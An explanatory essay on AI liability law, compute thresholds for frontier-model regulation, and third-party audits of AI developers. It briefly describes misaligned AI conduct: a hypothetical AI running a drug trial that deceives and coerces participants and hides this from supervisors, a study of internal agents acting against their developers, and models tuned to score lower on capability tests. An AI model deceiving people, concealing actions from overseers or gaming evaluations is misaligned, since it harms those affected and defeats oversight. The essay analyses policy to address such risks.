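AI development creates what economists call an externality, which here means harm to people outside a transaction. Tarn and its customers benefit from its model, but the injured hospital patients had no part in the deal. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, compares this with carbon dioxide. Governments can tax emissions because they are easy to measure, even though the damage is hard to trace to any one source. Weil prefers lawsuits to a tax for AI because the risk a release adds is hard to measure, but victims have a better chance of tracing the harm to a particular model.

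Negligence law doesn't make developers pay for all of this risk. A victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Weil writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his longer law review article, that under current law, not building or releasing the model doesn't count as such a precaution. Nobody knows how to make very capable models reliably safe, so the risk that remains after reasonable care could be large. Strict liability covers that risk. It also gives Tarn a reason to look for safeguards that no developer uses yet, whereas negligence mainly rewards established ones.

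But even strict liability fails for the worst harms, because nobody can sue after human extinction or a disaster that stops the courts from working. A smaller catastrophe could still bankrupt the developer and leave most victims unpaid. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, Weil said that insurance policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion. His earlier paper had treated harms of up to $1 trillion as insurable, but he said he would now start with a low limit and raise it for companies that could show they had more cover.

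Weil's solution is to make the company pay earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the danger. Courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation, partly because compensation alone may not deter bad conduct. Weil would add them when an AI system causes harm the company can afford to compensate, but the accident suggests that a catastrophe could easily have happened.

### A worked example: a clinical trial that could have gone worse

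Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces others into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants fall ill and each suffers $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million.

The trial has also shown that the system will deceive people to reach its goals. Suppose the jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. The jury divides this among the 100 plaintiffs, who each receive $20 million in punitive damages. The company pays $2.01 billion instead of $10 million, although no catastrophe has happened.

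This makes the company bear the whole risk only if such a lawsuit is certain to follow. If only one deployment in ten leads to a revealing accident, the company expects to pay 0.1 × $2 billion, or $200 million, which is a tenth of the risk it creates. The award would have to be $20 billion to cover the full risk. Weil does want to spread the expected cost of a catastrophe across the cases that reach court, but $20 billion is twice the largest insurance policy he describes. If near misses are rare, the damages for one could themselves bankrupt the company, which is the problem Weil designed them to solve.

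Weil accepts that his scheme works poorly if companies expect few near misses, or if they learn to prevent small accidents without making a large one less likely. He would therefore award high punitive damages only where the measures that prevent the small accident would also tend to prevent a catastrophe.

Such awards would be hard to win under current US law. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and courts hesitate to set them at many times the compensation, while in the example they are 200 times as high. Weil also knows of no precedent for basing them on a disaster that didn't happen, so he thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt his proposal.

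A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and experts disagree about that chance. Weil replies that regulators need a similar estimate to decide how strict to be, and must make it before any accident has shown how the system fails. He adds that juries can be imprecise as long as they don't consistently err in one direction. That holds only while the company can pay, because an award ten times too low saves it 90 percent of what it should have paid, while one ten times too high can't cost it more than it has.

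### When damages exceed the company's assets

Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale, who co-wrote the article that Weil was answering, argues that strict liability gives a company poor incentives when a disaster would bankrupt it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan describes a developer with $5 billion in assets and a 2 percent chance of causing $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose one of three safety programmes. The table shows what each would cost the company under strict liability and what it would cost society as a whole.

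| Safety programme | Price | Remaining risk | Price plus the company's expected loss | Price plus expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1 percent | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5 percent | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1 percent | $205 million | $400 million |

Society is best off with the comprehensive programme, but the company prefers the basic one because the company can't lose more than $5 billion, however much damage it does.

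A negligence rule can lead to a better choice. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, a company that adopts it spends $50 million and owes nothing, which is cheaper than $60 million. This advantage disappears if the court demands the comprehensive programme, because the company would have to spend an extra $190 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million. It would do better to keep the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan accepts that no liability rule can adequately deter harms this large.

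Weil's full proposal adds punitive damages and compulsory insurance to the strict liability in this example, with the required coverage rising with a model's dangerous capabilities. Before releasing a model, Tarn would have to persuade an insurer to cover it or investors to put up enough capital. A cautious insurer could therefore stop a company that was too confident about its model. This works much like a licence, except that an insurer makes the decision, and Weil calls it a bit of a hybrid between liability and advance regulation.

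Insurers usually want a cap on what they might owe, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out. Cristian Trout's proposal, based on the rules for nuclear power, includes one. A developer's liability would be strict, exclusive and limited, and the developer would have to insure against it. Exclusive liability means that victims can sue only the developer, not its suppliers or customers. The US took a similar approach in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear operators to buy insurance up to a limit and in effect leaves the public with the risk of larger losses.

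Weil rejects this model for AI because a cap spares developers the extreme losses he most wants them to consider. He argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, so liability there can serve mainly to compensate victims. No regulator can yet write rules that would make a highly capable AI system safe. His objection is strong against a low cap but weaker against a high one. The company in the table can't pay more than $5 billion even if its liability is unlimited. If the law capped its liability at $10 billion and required it to insure the full amount, victims could recover twice as much, and the insurer would have a reason to check the company's safety work.

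Another proposal, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025), would make other frontier developers cover the remaining damages if one causes a catastrophe and runs out of money. Riskier companies would pay more, under a formula based on factors such as computing power and AI revenue. Friedman, then a law student, borrowed the idea from the state funds that pay claims when an American insurer fails.

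Sharing liability would raise more money, but probably not enough for the worst cases. If ten companies with $5 billion each had to cover the $200 billion disaster, they could pay a quarter of it. Friedman himself cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. His stronger argument is that companies would watch one another. A developer that might have to pay for a rival's mistake has a reason to share safety tools and demand outside audits. Developers could also set up a jointly owned insurer, as many large US law firms have done.

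A company might become more reckless if it expected its rivals to pay for the harm it caused. Friedman's simplest remedy is to make the company spend everything it has before they pay anything. The company would then have no more to lose than it does today, so any extra caution must come from its rivals. They would have little reason to be more careful if courts rarely found the company liable, since they pay only when it is.

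### The Future of Life Institute's bill

*AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, July 2026) is a template for state legislation that would declare frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity, the legal category that covers storing explosives in populated areas. A developer that had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a training run would be strictly liable if its model caused at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries would be totaled over 12 months across all of a developer's models, so 100 deaths in separate incidents would meet the threshold.

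If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them, and that company could then seek shares from the others. A developer that published its weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years. The bill would exempt customers, cloud providers and universities from this new liability and bar developers from using contracts to pass the cost on to them.

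The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) supports the bill partly because victims can't easily prove negligence when the developer keeps the records of a model's design and training private. Strict liability would remove that burden.

The bill adopts part of Weil's programme but omits the insurance requirement and punitive damages for near misses. It wouldn't apply to the clinical trial, which injured too few people. It probably wouldn't cover the attack on the hospital group either, unless a court decided that the hospitals were critical infrastructure. In a $200 billion disaster, victims could still collect only what the responsible companies had. The bill would matter most for harms in between, such as a $3 billion cyberattack, which a large developer could pay for. It is therefore better suited to compensating victims of such harms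 than to deterring the catastrophes that worry Weil most.

### Objections from people who fear catastrophe

Ramakrishnan disputes Weil's claim that negligence law can't reach the decision to release a model. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it knowingly sells a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Similarly, a court could find Tarn careless for releasing its model at all. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

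This weakens Weil's argument but doesn't defeat it. A drug too harmful for anyone has no good use, while a model with a small chance of causing a catastrophe could be useful to millions. A jury might well decide releasing it was reasonable. Victims of a resulting catastrophe would then recover nothing under negligence, and the developer would have had no reason to count that risk as a cost.

Ramakrishnan sees the usefulness of such a model as a reason to prefer negligence. A developer earns only part of the benefit its model brings to society, so if it has to pay for all the harm, it may withhold models or abilities that do more good than damage. A model that finds software flaws, for example, can help both attackers and the people who repair the flaws. Weil proposes subsidising the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change Tarn's decision about a particular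 ability, because Tarn would get the money either way and could still reduce its liability by removing the ability. Only a subsidy for that ability would help, and he doubts a government could design one for each of a model's many uses.

A company that says strict liability would keep useful models off the market can therefore cite a scholar who takes catastrophe seriously. But Ramakrishnan also wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks, with independent parties checking their work before any harm occurs. A company that also opposes those checks shares only part of his view.

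Liability can also discourage a company from learning about its own risks, since its test results may become evidence against it. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues suggested that strict liability might help, because victims would no longer need evidence of carelessness. Two years later, Ramakrishnan called this a partial cure at most. Victims must still prove that the model caused their injury, and evidence of that is worth more to them under strict liability, so the company has more reason to avoid creating it. Suppose Tarn is choosing between publishing its weights and keeping the model on its own servers, where it can log what users do. Publication makes it harder to prove which model an attacker used. Strict liability would remove one reason not to publish, which is that a jury in a negligence case might treat this riskier choice as careless.

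Some people in the AI safety community would drop strict liability and focus on defining what developers must do. They argue that a negligence rule could encourage as much caution if it set high standards and made developers prove they had met them. They also reject the comparison with explosives, because everyone agrees that explosives are dangerous, while experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a global catastrophe.

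Weil replies that training frontier models is clearly not a common activity, because it takes so much computing power. The remaining dispute under the usual legal test is whether it creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Ramakrishnan expects the comparison to become harder to defend as more companies build models with dangerous abilities. A legislature could settle the matter by statute, as the Future of Life Institute proposes.

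The same safety-minded critics doubt that legislatures will adopt strict liability while governments compete to lead in AI. Europe's experience is mixed evidence, since its AI liability proposal failed but its no-fault rules for defective products passed. Victims there will still have to prove a defect, which can be almost as hard as proving carelessness. Whether legislatures are likely to adopt strict liability is also a separate question from whether it would reduce the danger.

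The article by van der Merwe and colleagues is more favourable to liability as a supplement to regulation. Courts can judge new technology case by case, and a company may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. The threat of damages gives developers another reason to obey safety rules, and sometimes to do more than they require. But lawsuits can take years, and they deal badly with harms such as election interference that don't injure anyone's body or property. Companies that underestimate their own risks will be the least deterred. To address delay and overconfidence, Weil proposes legislation passed in advance and compulsory insurance. He accepts that harms courts can't handle may require other rules, including some direct regulation of published weights.

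Ramakrishnan once held a view closer to Weil's. In September 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed safety regulation might be premature and that the US should build on liability law instead. By 2026 he thought that highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and that it had become urgent to regulate before harm occurred. He and Weil agree that developers understand their models better than officials do. Weil concludes from this that the law should make developers pay for the risks and let them work out how to reduce them, while Ramakrishnan concludes that it must make them investigate and disclose those risks, because the fear of being sued gives them a reason not to look.

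## Compute thresholds as the trigger for regulation

A law that makes developers investigate or pay for their risks must specify which developers it covers. The EU and several American states start with the amount of computation used to train a model. Supporters call this the best first filter available. Critics think it is a poor measure of danger, and newer ways of building and running models have strengthened their case.

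### Estimating training compute

Engineers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations. It then works backwards to find how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error, which takes about four more.

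For a model with 400 billion (4 × 10¹¹) parameters trained on 15 trillion (1.5 × 10¹³) tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but about a third of California's threshold of 10²⁶.

An inspector can check this figure against the developer's hardware. Tarn's 50,000 chips, for example, would need about three weeks to train this model.

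In some models, each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters, and only those count in the formula. If that fraction were a tenth in the example, the total would be 3.6 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds. The formula also leaves out later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which the American state laws include.

### Thresholds in current law

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate other models with equivalent capabilities or impact, according to the consolidated text on its *Article 51* page.

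California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

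| Jurisdiction | Training compute | What else decides who is covered |
|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10²⁵ | The Commission can add models below the threshold |
| California | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million brings heavier duties |
| New York (from January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ | The same revenue test, with an exemption for academic research at accredited universities |
| Illinois | More than 10²⁶ | A revenue test |
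| South Korea | More than 10²⁶ | State-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights |

South Korea's position is unclear. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists those three criteria, apparently as a combined test. But Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026) reports that the final decree omitted safety provisions that officials had announced while drafting it.

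The US federal government has moved away from compute thresholds. President Biden's 2023 order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. The June 2026 order instead uses a classified test of hacking ability to select models.

### Why use compute as a first filter?

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) make the fullest case for using compute as the trigger. They argue that no other measure is both easy to check and available early enough. They wrote the paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which also conducted the 2023 survey of best practices.

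Because Tarn can estimate its total training compute before it starts training, a law can require strong security while the weights exist only on Tarn's servers. Outsiders can check the figure because a cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, without seeing the model or its data. Training also costs more as compute rises. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a high threshold exempts most universities and small companies.

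Compute is only indirectly linked to risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capabilities, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. Each of these correlations is imperfect, and risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

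Because the measure is crude, they would attach mostly cheap duties to it, such as notifying the government and testing the model. The test results would then determine which expensive safeguards the developer needs. A few precautions could apply from the start, provided the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary. American environmental regulators similarly check whether a pollutant exceeds a set concentration before doing a full risk assessment.

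When officials use a compute threshold to choose which models to test, false alarms do much less harm than misses. Suppose developers release 100 models in a year, ten of them above the threshold, and two of the 100 are dangerous. If both dangerous models are above the threshold, officials find them by testing ten models instead of 100, despite eight false alarms. If one is below the threshold, officials miss it however well they test the ten.

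Outsiders can check compute more easily in theory than in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists cloud billing records among the tools that regulators could use now, but these records don't cover a company's own data centres. Software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy when nobody was trying to hide it, but no one has systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, finds that the EU, US and UK schemes all relied on figures that developers reported themselves. An inspector could still audit those figures more easily than a claim about what a model can do.

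### Hooker's case against, and her employer

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concluded that the thresholds governments had adopted were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She pointed out that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over another number, and that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

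Much of her evidence concerns small models that outperform large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed BLOOM, which had 176 billion. Better data, better training methods and new designs can make up for a model's smaller size. But these comparisons are based on parameters, not operations. Under the formula, a model with a tenth of the parameters uses as much compute if it is trained on ten times as many tokens. The examples therefore show that size is a poor guide to ability, but they don't establish the stronger claim that compute is a poor guide too.

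Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* acknowledges that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, but argues that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. If new dangers appear first in these models, a compute threshold can catch them there but still miss later models that were trained with less compute and pose the same dangers.

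Hooker's complaint about measurement is harder to answer. The laws she examined didn't specify in enough detail how to count operations, so a developer near the threshold could choose whichever method gave the lower figure. Heim and Koessler replied that such details mattered little while the largest training runs were growing fourfold each year. That is true for models far above the threshold, but the details still matter for a model just below it. They would also leave fine-tuning out of the count because in almost all the cases they knew of it added no more than 14 percent to the total, though that would be enough to push a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations past a threshold of 10²⁶.

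She also objected that the thresholds ignored models already in use, which could produce toxic text or leak private data. Heim and Koessler agree that such harms need rules, but want those rules to apply regardless of compute. This part of the dispute is about which harms a law should address. The state laws concern catastrophes, so toxic text is outside their purpose.

Hooker proposed replacing the fixed number with a threshold that moves each year to cover a set percentage of new models, ranked by an index of several measures. This would stop the number of regulated models from growing faster than the number of releases. But Tarn could not know in January whether it would be covered, because that would depend on what its rivals released. A dangerous model could also drop out of the top group only because others scored higher.

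When Hooker wrote the essay, she was head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the language model developer Cohere. She was therefore not an independent expert, and a developer that quotes her against compute thresholds is quoting another developer's employee. Some of the successful small models in her essay, including Aya 23, were Cohere's own. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), published the same month as the essay, turned her argument into advice for policymakers.

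Her employer's interest doesn't clearly explain her position, though. Command R, another Cohere model she mentions, had 35 billion parameters. By the formula, a model of that size would need about 48 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold, more than three times as many as the model in the worked example. The threshold probably spared Command R while burdening larger rivals, whereas an index based on performance might have covered it. But a company that hopes to build bigger models has reason to oppose any threshold it may cross. A legislator counting independent critics should leave Hooker out but should still answer her arguments.

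### Capability that training compute doesn't count

Ansari (2026), who does not work at an AI company, makes much of the same criticism as Hooker and adds newer reasons for it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari argues that a model's abilities increasingly depend on what happens after training. Users can let a model reason for longer or try a problem many times, and they can connect it to software tools and a memory so that it works as an agent.

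None of the thresholds in the table counts the compute a model uses when it attempts a task repeatedly, though repetition can make success much more likely. A model needs about two operations per parameter to produce a token, so the 400-billion-parameter model uses about 8 × 10¹¹ per token. If it makes 100 attempts at breaking into a network and writes a million tokens each time, it uses about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly 1/450,000 of the compute used to train it. If each attempt has a 3 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

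Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length, though these figures are illustrative. Heim and Koessler cite estimates from 2023 that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. By those estimates, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, a range that includes the American threshold.

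Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, creates a second gap. Suppose a company uses the 400-billion-parameter model to teach one with 30 billion parameters. The smaller model trains on 10 trillion tokens, a tenth of them generated by the larger one. Training takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations and generating the data takes another 8 × 10²³. The total, 2.6 × 10²⁴, is about a quarter of the EU threshold. The EU Act's recitals count the compute used to generate such data, while California's definition doesn't mention it, but the smaller model falls below both thresholds either way. If it learned the larger model's hacking skills, a filter based on compute would miss them.

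More efficient training methods can also put capable models below the threshold. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that a threshold makes this worse by rewarding developers for using less compute. That extra reward is probably small, since Tarn would already save about $100 million by cutting its run from 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁶. But the regulator has the same problem whether a capable model falls below the threshold through evasion or ordinary progress.

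More and more models cross the fixed thresholds. According to Ansari's paper on hardware, the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months, growing 350 million-fold in 13 years. One forecast is that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. In the same forecast, only about 14 to 16 models at any time will be within a factor of ten of the largest run.

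These trends give regulators reasons both to lower a threshold and to raise it. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, because less compute is now needed for the same ability. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, because a fixed threshold covers smaller companies each year. Any evidence that the models above the threshold are harmless is also a reason to raise it. Changing the number can't meet both demands, which is why *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), prepared at the governor's request, advised officials to be ready to change what the threshold measures as well as the number.

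### Capability thresholds and combined triggers

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, not on how much compute was used to train it. A law covering every model that can break into a hardened network would apply whether the ability came from a huge training run, distillation or long reasoning. But officials can't apply the threshold until there is a model to test. A developer can also tune a model to score lower on a particular test without making it much less capable. It is harder to get under a compute threshold without losing much capability.

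California's law favours measures with the strengths that Heim and Koessler describe. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider three criteria on which a capability threshold would do poorly: whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

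Most proposals therefore combine measures, and the effect depends on whether the law requires all of them or only one. The EU requires only one, so the Commission could designate the distilled model despite its low compute. California and New York impose their heavier duties only on companies that exceed both the compute threshold and the revenue threshold. Neither state's law covers the distilled model, even if its developer has high revenue and the model is good at hacking.

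California's legislators left this gap deliberately. To meet opponents' concerns, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold, according to the California State Assembly. The act acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Covering companies that met either threshold would have closed the gap, but a small company could not have been sure from its compute alone that the law didn't apply.

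### Rules for the developer instead of the model

A law's trigger could also be a characteristic of the company rather than of a model, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025. Ball later combined this idea with private auditors. Such a law might cover every company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research, whatever models it trains. Tarn could not avoid the law by distilling a model or switching to a more efficient method, and its duties would also cover unreleased models and updates.

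California's financial test uses revenue, so it may not cover a start-up that has raised $3 billion from investors but sold nothing. If that start-up trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, it must publish basic information and report incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. A test based on spending would cover it. Neither test would cover a small company that distils a dangerous model cheaply, so company-based rules share the main weakness of compute thresholds.

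In its comments on the California report, the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considered developer-level thresholds, such as those based on spending or revenue, but preferred compute thresholds for now, combined with other measures. It argued that a threshold should be clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with risk, and that compute best meets these criteria. Spending and revenue are also measurable, but a large company may spend its money on harmless products. The two approaches work better together, because a company test identifies developers that can afford extensive duties and a model test identifies those near the frontier.

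### What compute should not decide

Heim and Koessler, Hooker, and Ansari all agree that training compute alone is not enough to judge a model's danger, and most of the OECD's panel agreed. Ansari still considers compute thresholds useful for an initial screening. Hooker wants to stop using compute as the only measure for sorting models, which leaves room for it as one of several. Hooker and Ansari still disagree with Heim and Koessler, mostly about how many dangerous models a compute filter would miss, and how soon.

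The existing laws largely stay within this limit. In California, a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish information and report incidents, and a large developer must also assess the model's risks. Crossing the threshold doesn't make the model illegal or establish that it is dangerous, so if Tarn opposes the law because compute can't measure danger, it is objecting to something the law doesn't do.

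The same objection is stronger against the Future of Life Institute's liability bill, which would make a developer above 10²⁶ strictly liable for a catastrophe while leaving a developer just below it under the ordinary rules. Victims of an attack that used the distilled model would have a harder case than victims of the same attack carried out with a larger one. Heim and Koessler, the strongest defenders of compute thresholds, write that liability after harm should not depend on these thresholds.

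## Mandatory third-party audits

A threshold only identifies which developers a law should cover. The surveys showed that most independent experts also want outsiders to check what those developers do. But the experts disagree about whether the law should require these checks, and about nearly every detail of how auditors should do them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent proposal. It would give auditors deep access to confidential information so that they could verify a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its practices against relevant standards. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, now works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. The co-authors include Gabriel Weil, who would put liability first; Ketan Ramakrishnan, who would not; Yoshua Bengio, who wants licences; and Dean Ball, who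 opposes approving models one at a time. They did not all endorse every claim, and some work for organisations that evaluate AI. Even so, few other proposals in this field have brought together people who disagree about so much else.

They recommend eight next steps, none of which is a general legal duty to undergo an audit. For instance, they would have governments require audits of the AI they buy and set up a body to supervise auditors. The argument for a general mandate is that careless companies can decline a voluntary audit, so the developers who volunteer tend to be those who least need one. The argument for waiting is that a mandate would create immediate demand for auditors, who take years to train well, so companies may hire bad ones.

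### The model or the company

Auditors can test what Tarn's model can do and how well its safeguards work. They can also examine the company itself, including who could steal the weights, how staff use unreleased models, and whether managers can overrule the safety team. Brundage and colleagues favour auditing the company as well as the model because a model can cause harm before its release, as the break-in at Hugging Face later showed.

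METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has tried both. In June 2026, it ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). A few months earlier, it had studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and the risk that these agents might act against their developers' wishes. That pilot exercise led to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

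Good procedures don't guarantee a safe model, which is the drawback of auditing a company's procedures. In Illinois, for example, a company can pass easily if it wrote itself an undemanding safety framework. Brundage and colleagues would also measure the company against regulations and the industry's best practices, and would have auditors consider addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, which the state laws on catastrophic risk leave out. A broader audit could catch more problems, but it would need experts in more subjects, and they are already hard to find.

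### What the auditor may see

Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential material, take fewer statements on trust and consider the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second, as a near-term goal, for the leading developers. They don't think anyone can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth.

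METR relied mostly on evidence from Anthropic when it assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. According to METR's summary (2026), Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made one employee available for an interview. METR could also run a few tests of its own over ten business days.

Anthropic has since given METR much more. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in the team's first results, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose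 that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR's staff had learned more than before, but the public still had to take much of the argument on trust.

Brundage and colleagues accept that developers have good reasons to keep many details secret. They suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive files on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, and giving the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators. So they would agree with Tarn if it objected to publishing its training methods, but not if it refused to show them to an auditor.

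### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor has less reason to report a problem if the company can replace it. Say an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from Tarn and expects to keep the contract for five more years. It finds a serious flaw and knows that Tarn will dismiss it if it reports the flaw. Keeping quiet preserves $5 million in profit. If there is a 3 percent chance of getting caught, and getting caught would cost the auditor $100 million in fines and lost business, the expected penalty is only $3 million, so keeping quiet is more profitable.

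A public body could assign the auditor and pay a fixed fee, so the auditor would gain nothing by keeping quiet. Or inspectors could recheck enough audits to raise the chance of discovery to 10 percent. The expected penalty would then be $10 million, more than the contract is worth.

Financial auditing in the United States relied too little on either remedy until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after overstating its profits for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the audit in 2000 and $27 million from other work for Enron, so an honest report could have cost it both. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A listed company's auditor is now hired by a committee of independent directors instead of the managers, and may not sell the company most kinds of consulting. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB)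 to inspect auditors and punish bad work.

Companies still pay their auditors, though, and inspectors keep finding poor work. In 2023, the board's inspectors judged that in about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed, the auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion. That figure overstates how common bad audits are, because inspectors tend to pick the riskier ones. But an oversight board for AI would probably have a harder job, because accountants have detailed rules for what a company's books should contain and AI auditors have nothing comparable.

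An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat is better evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. Factories there chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For one group of factories, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Because these changes were made together, the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. A pollution reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about whether an AI model is safe.

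Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards similar to those in finance. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms and wait before taking a job at a company they had audited. The researchers also call for urgent work on how to pay auditors so that they depend less on the companies they audit.

METR took no payment for its work on Mythos 5.1, but it still depended on Anthropic in other ways. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, and METR needed Anthropic's permission to see anything confidential. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.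 Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants. METR's conclusions may still be right, and some have been unwelcome to Anthropic. But the case shows that a law can't secure auditors' independence by regulating fees alone, and would also have to give them a right of access that the company can't revoke.

### Accreditation

Brundage and colleagues share the OECD panel's preference for accredited auditors. They would create an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialities, so that one firm might qualify to check information security and another to test for dangerous capabilities. They would also set up a nonprofit equivalent of the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval.

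Until the field settles on good methods, it is hard to decide what an auditor must know. New York City's law on hiring software, which Guha and colleagues discuss, shows the trouble with requiring audits before there is agreement on what they should cover. But if legislators wait for perfect standards, auditors will have fewer chances to develop them. A specialised accreditation could start with subjects such as computer security, where established tests already exist, and add harder ones later.

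Some supporters of audits agree with Tarn that there are too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues list growing the profession quickly without losing quality among the most urgent challenges. The shortage is a reason to start later or narrow the first audit, but not to abandon the requirement, since companies have little reason to pay for more auditors if audits will never be required.

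### Should a failed audit stop a release?

The Illinois law relies on fines. A stricter law could forbid Tarn to release a model until the model passes an audit, which would amount to a licence and increase the pressure on the auditor. If a three-month delay costs Tarn $300 million in sales, Tarn has far more reason to look for a lenient auditor than if the worst outcome is a $1 million fine.

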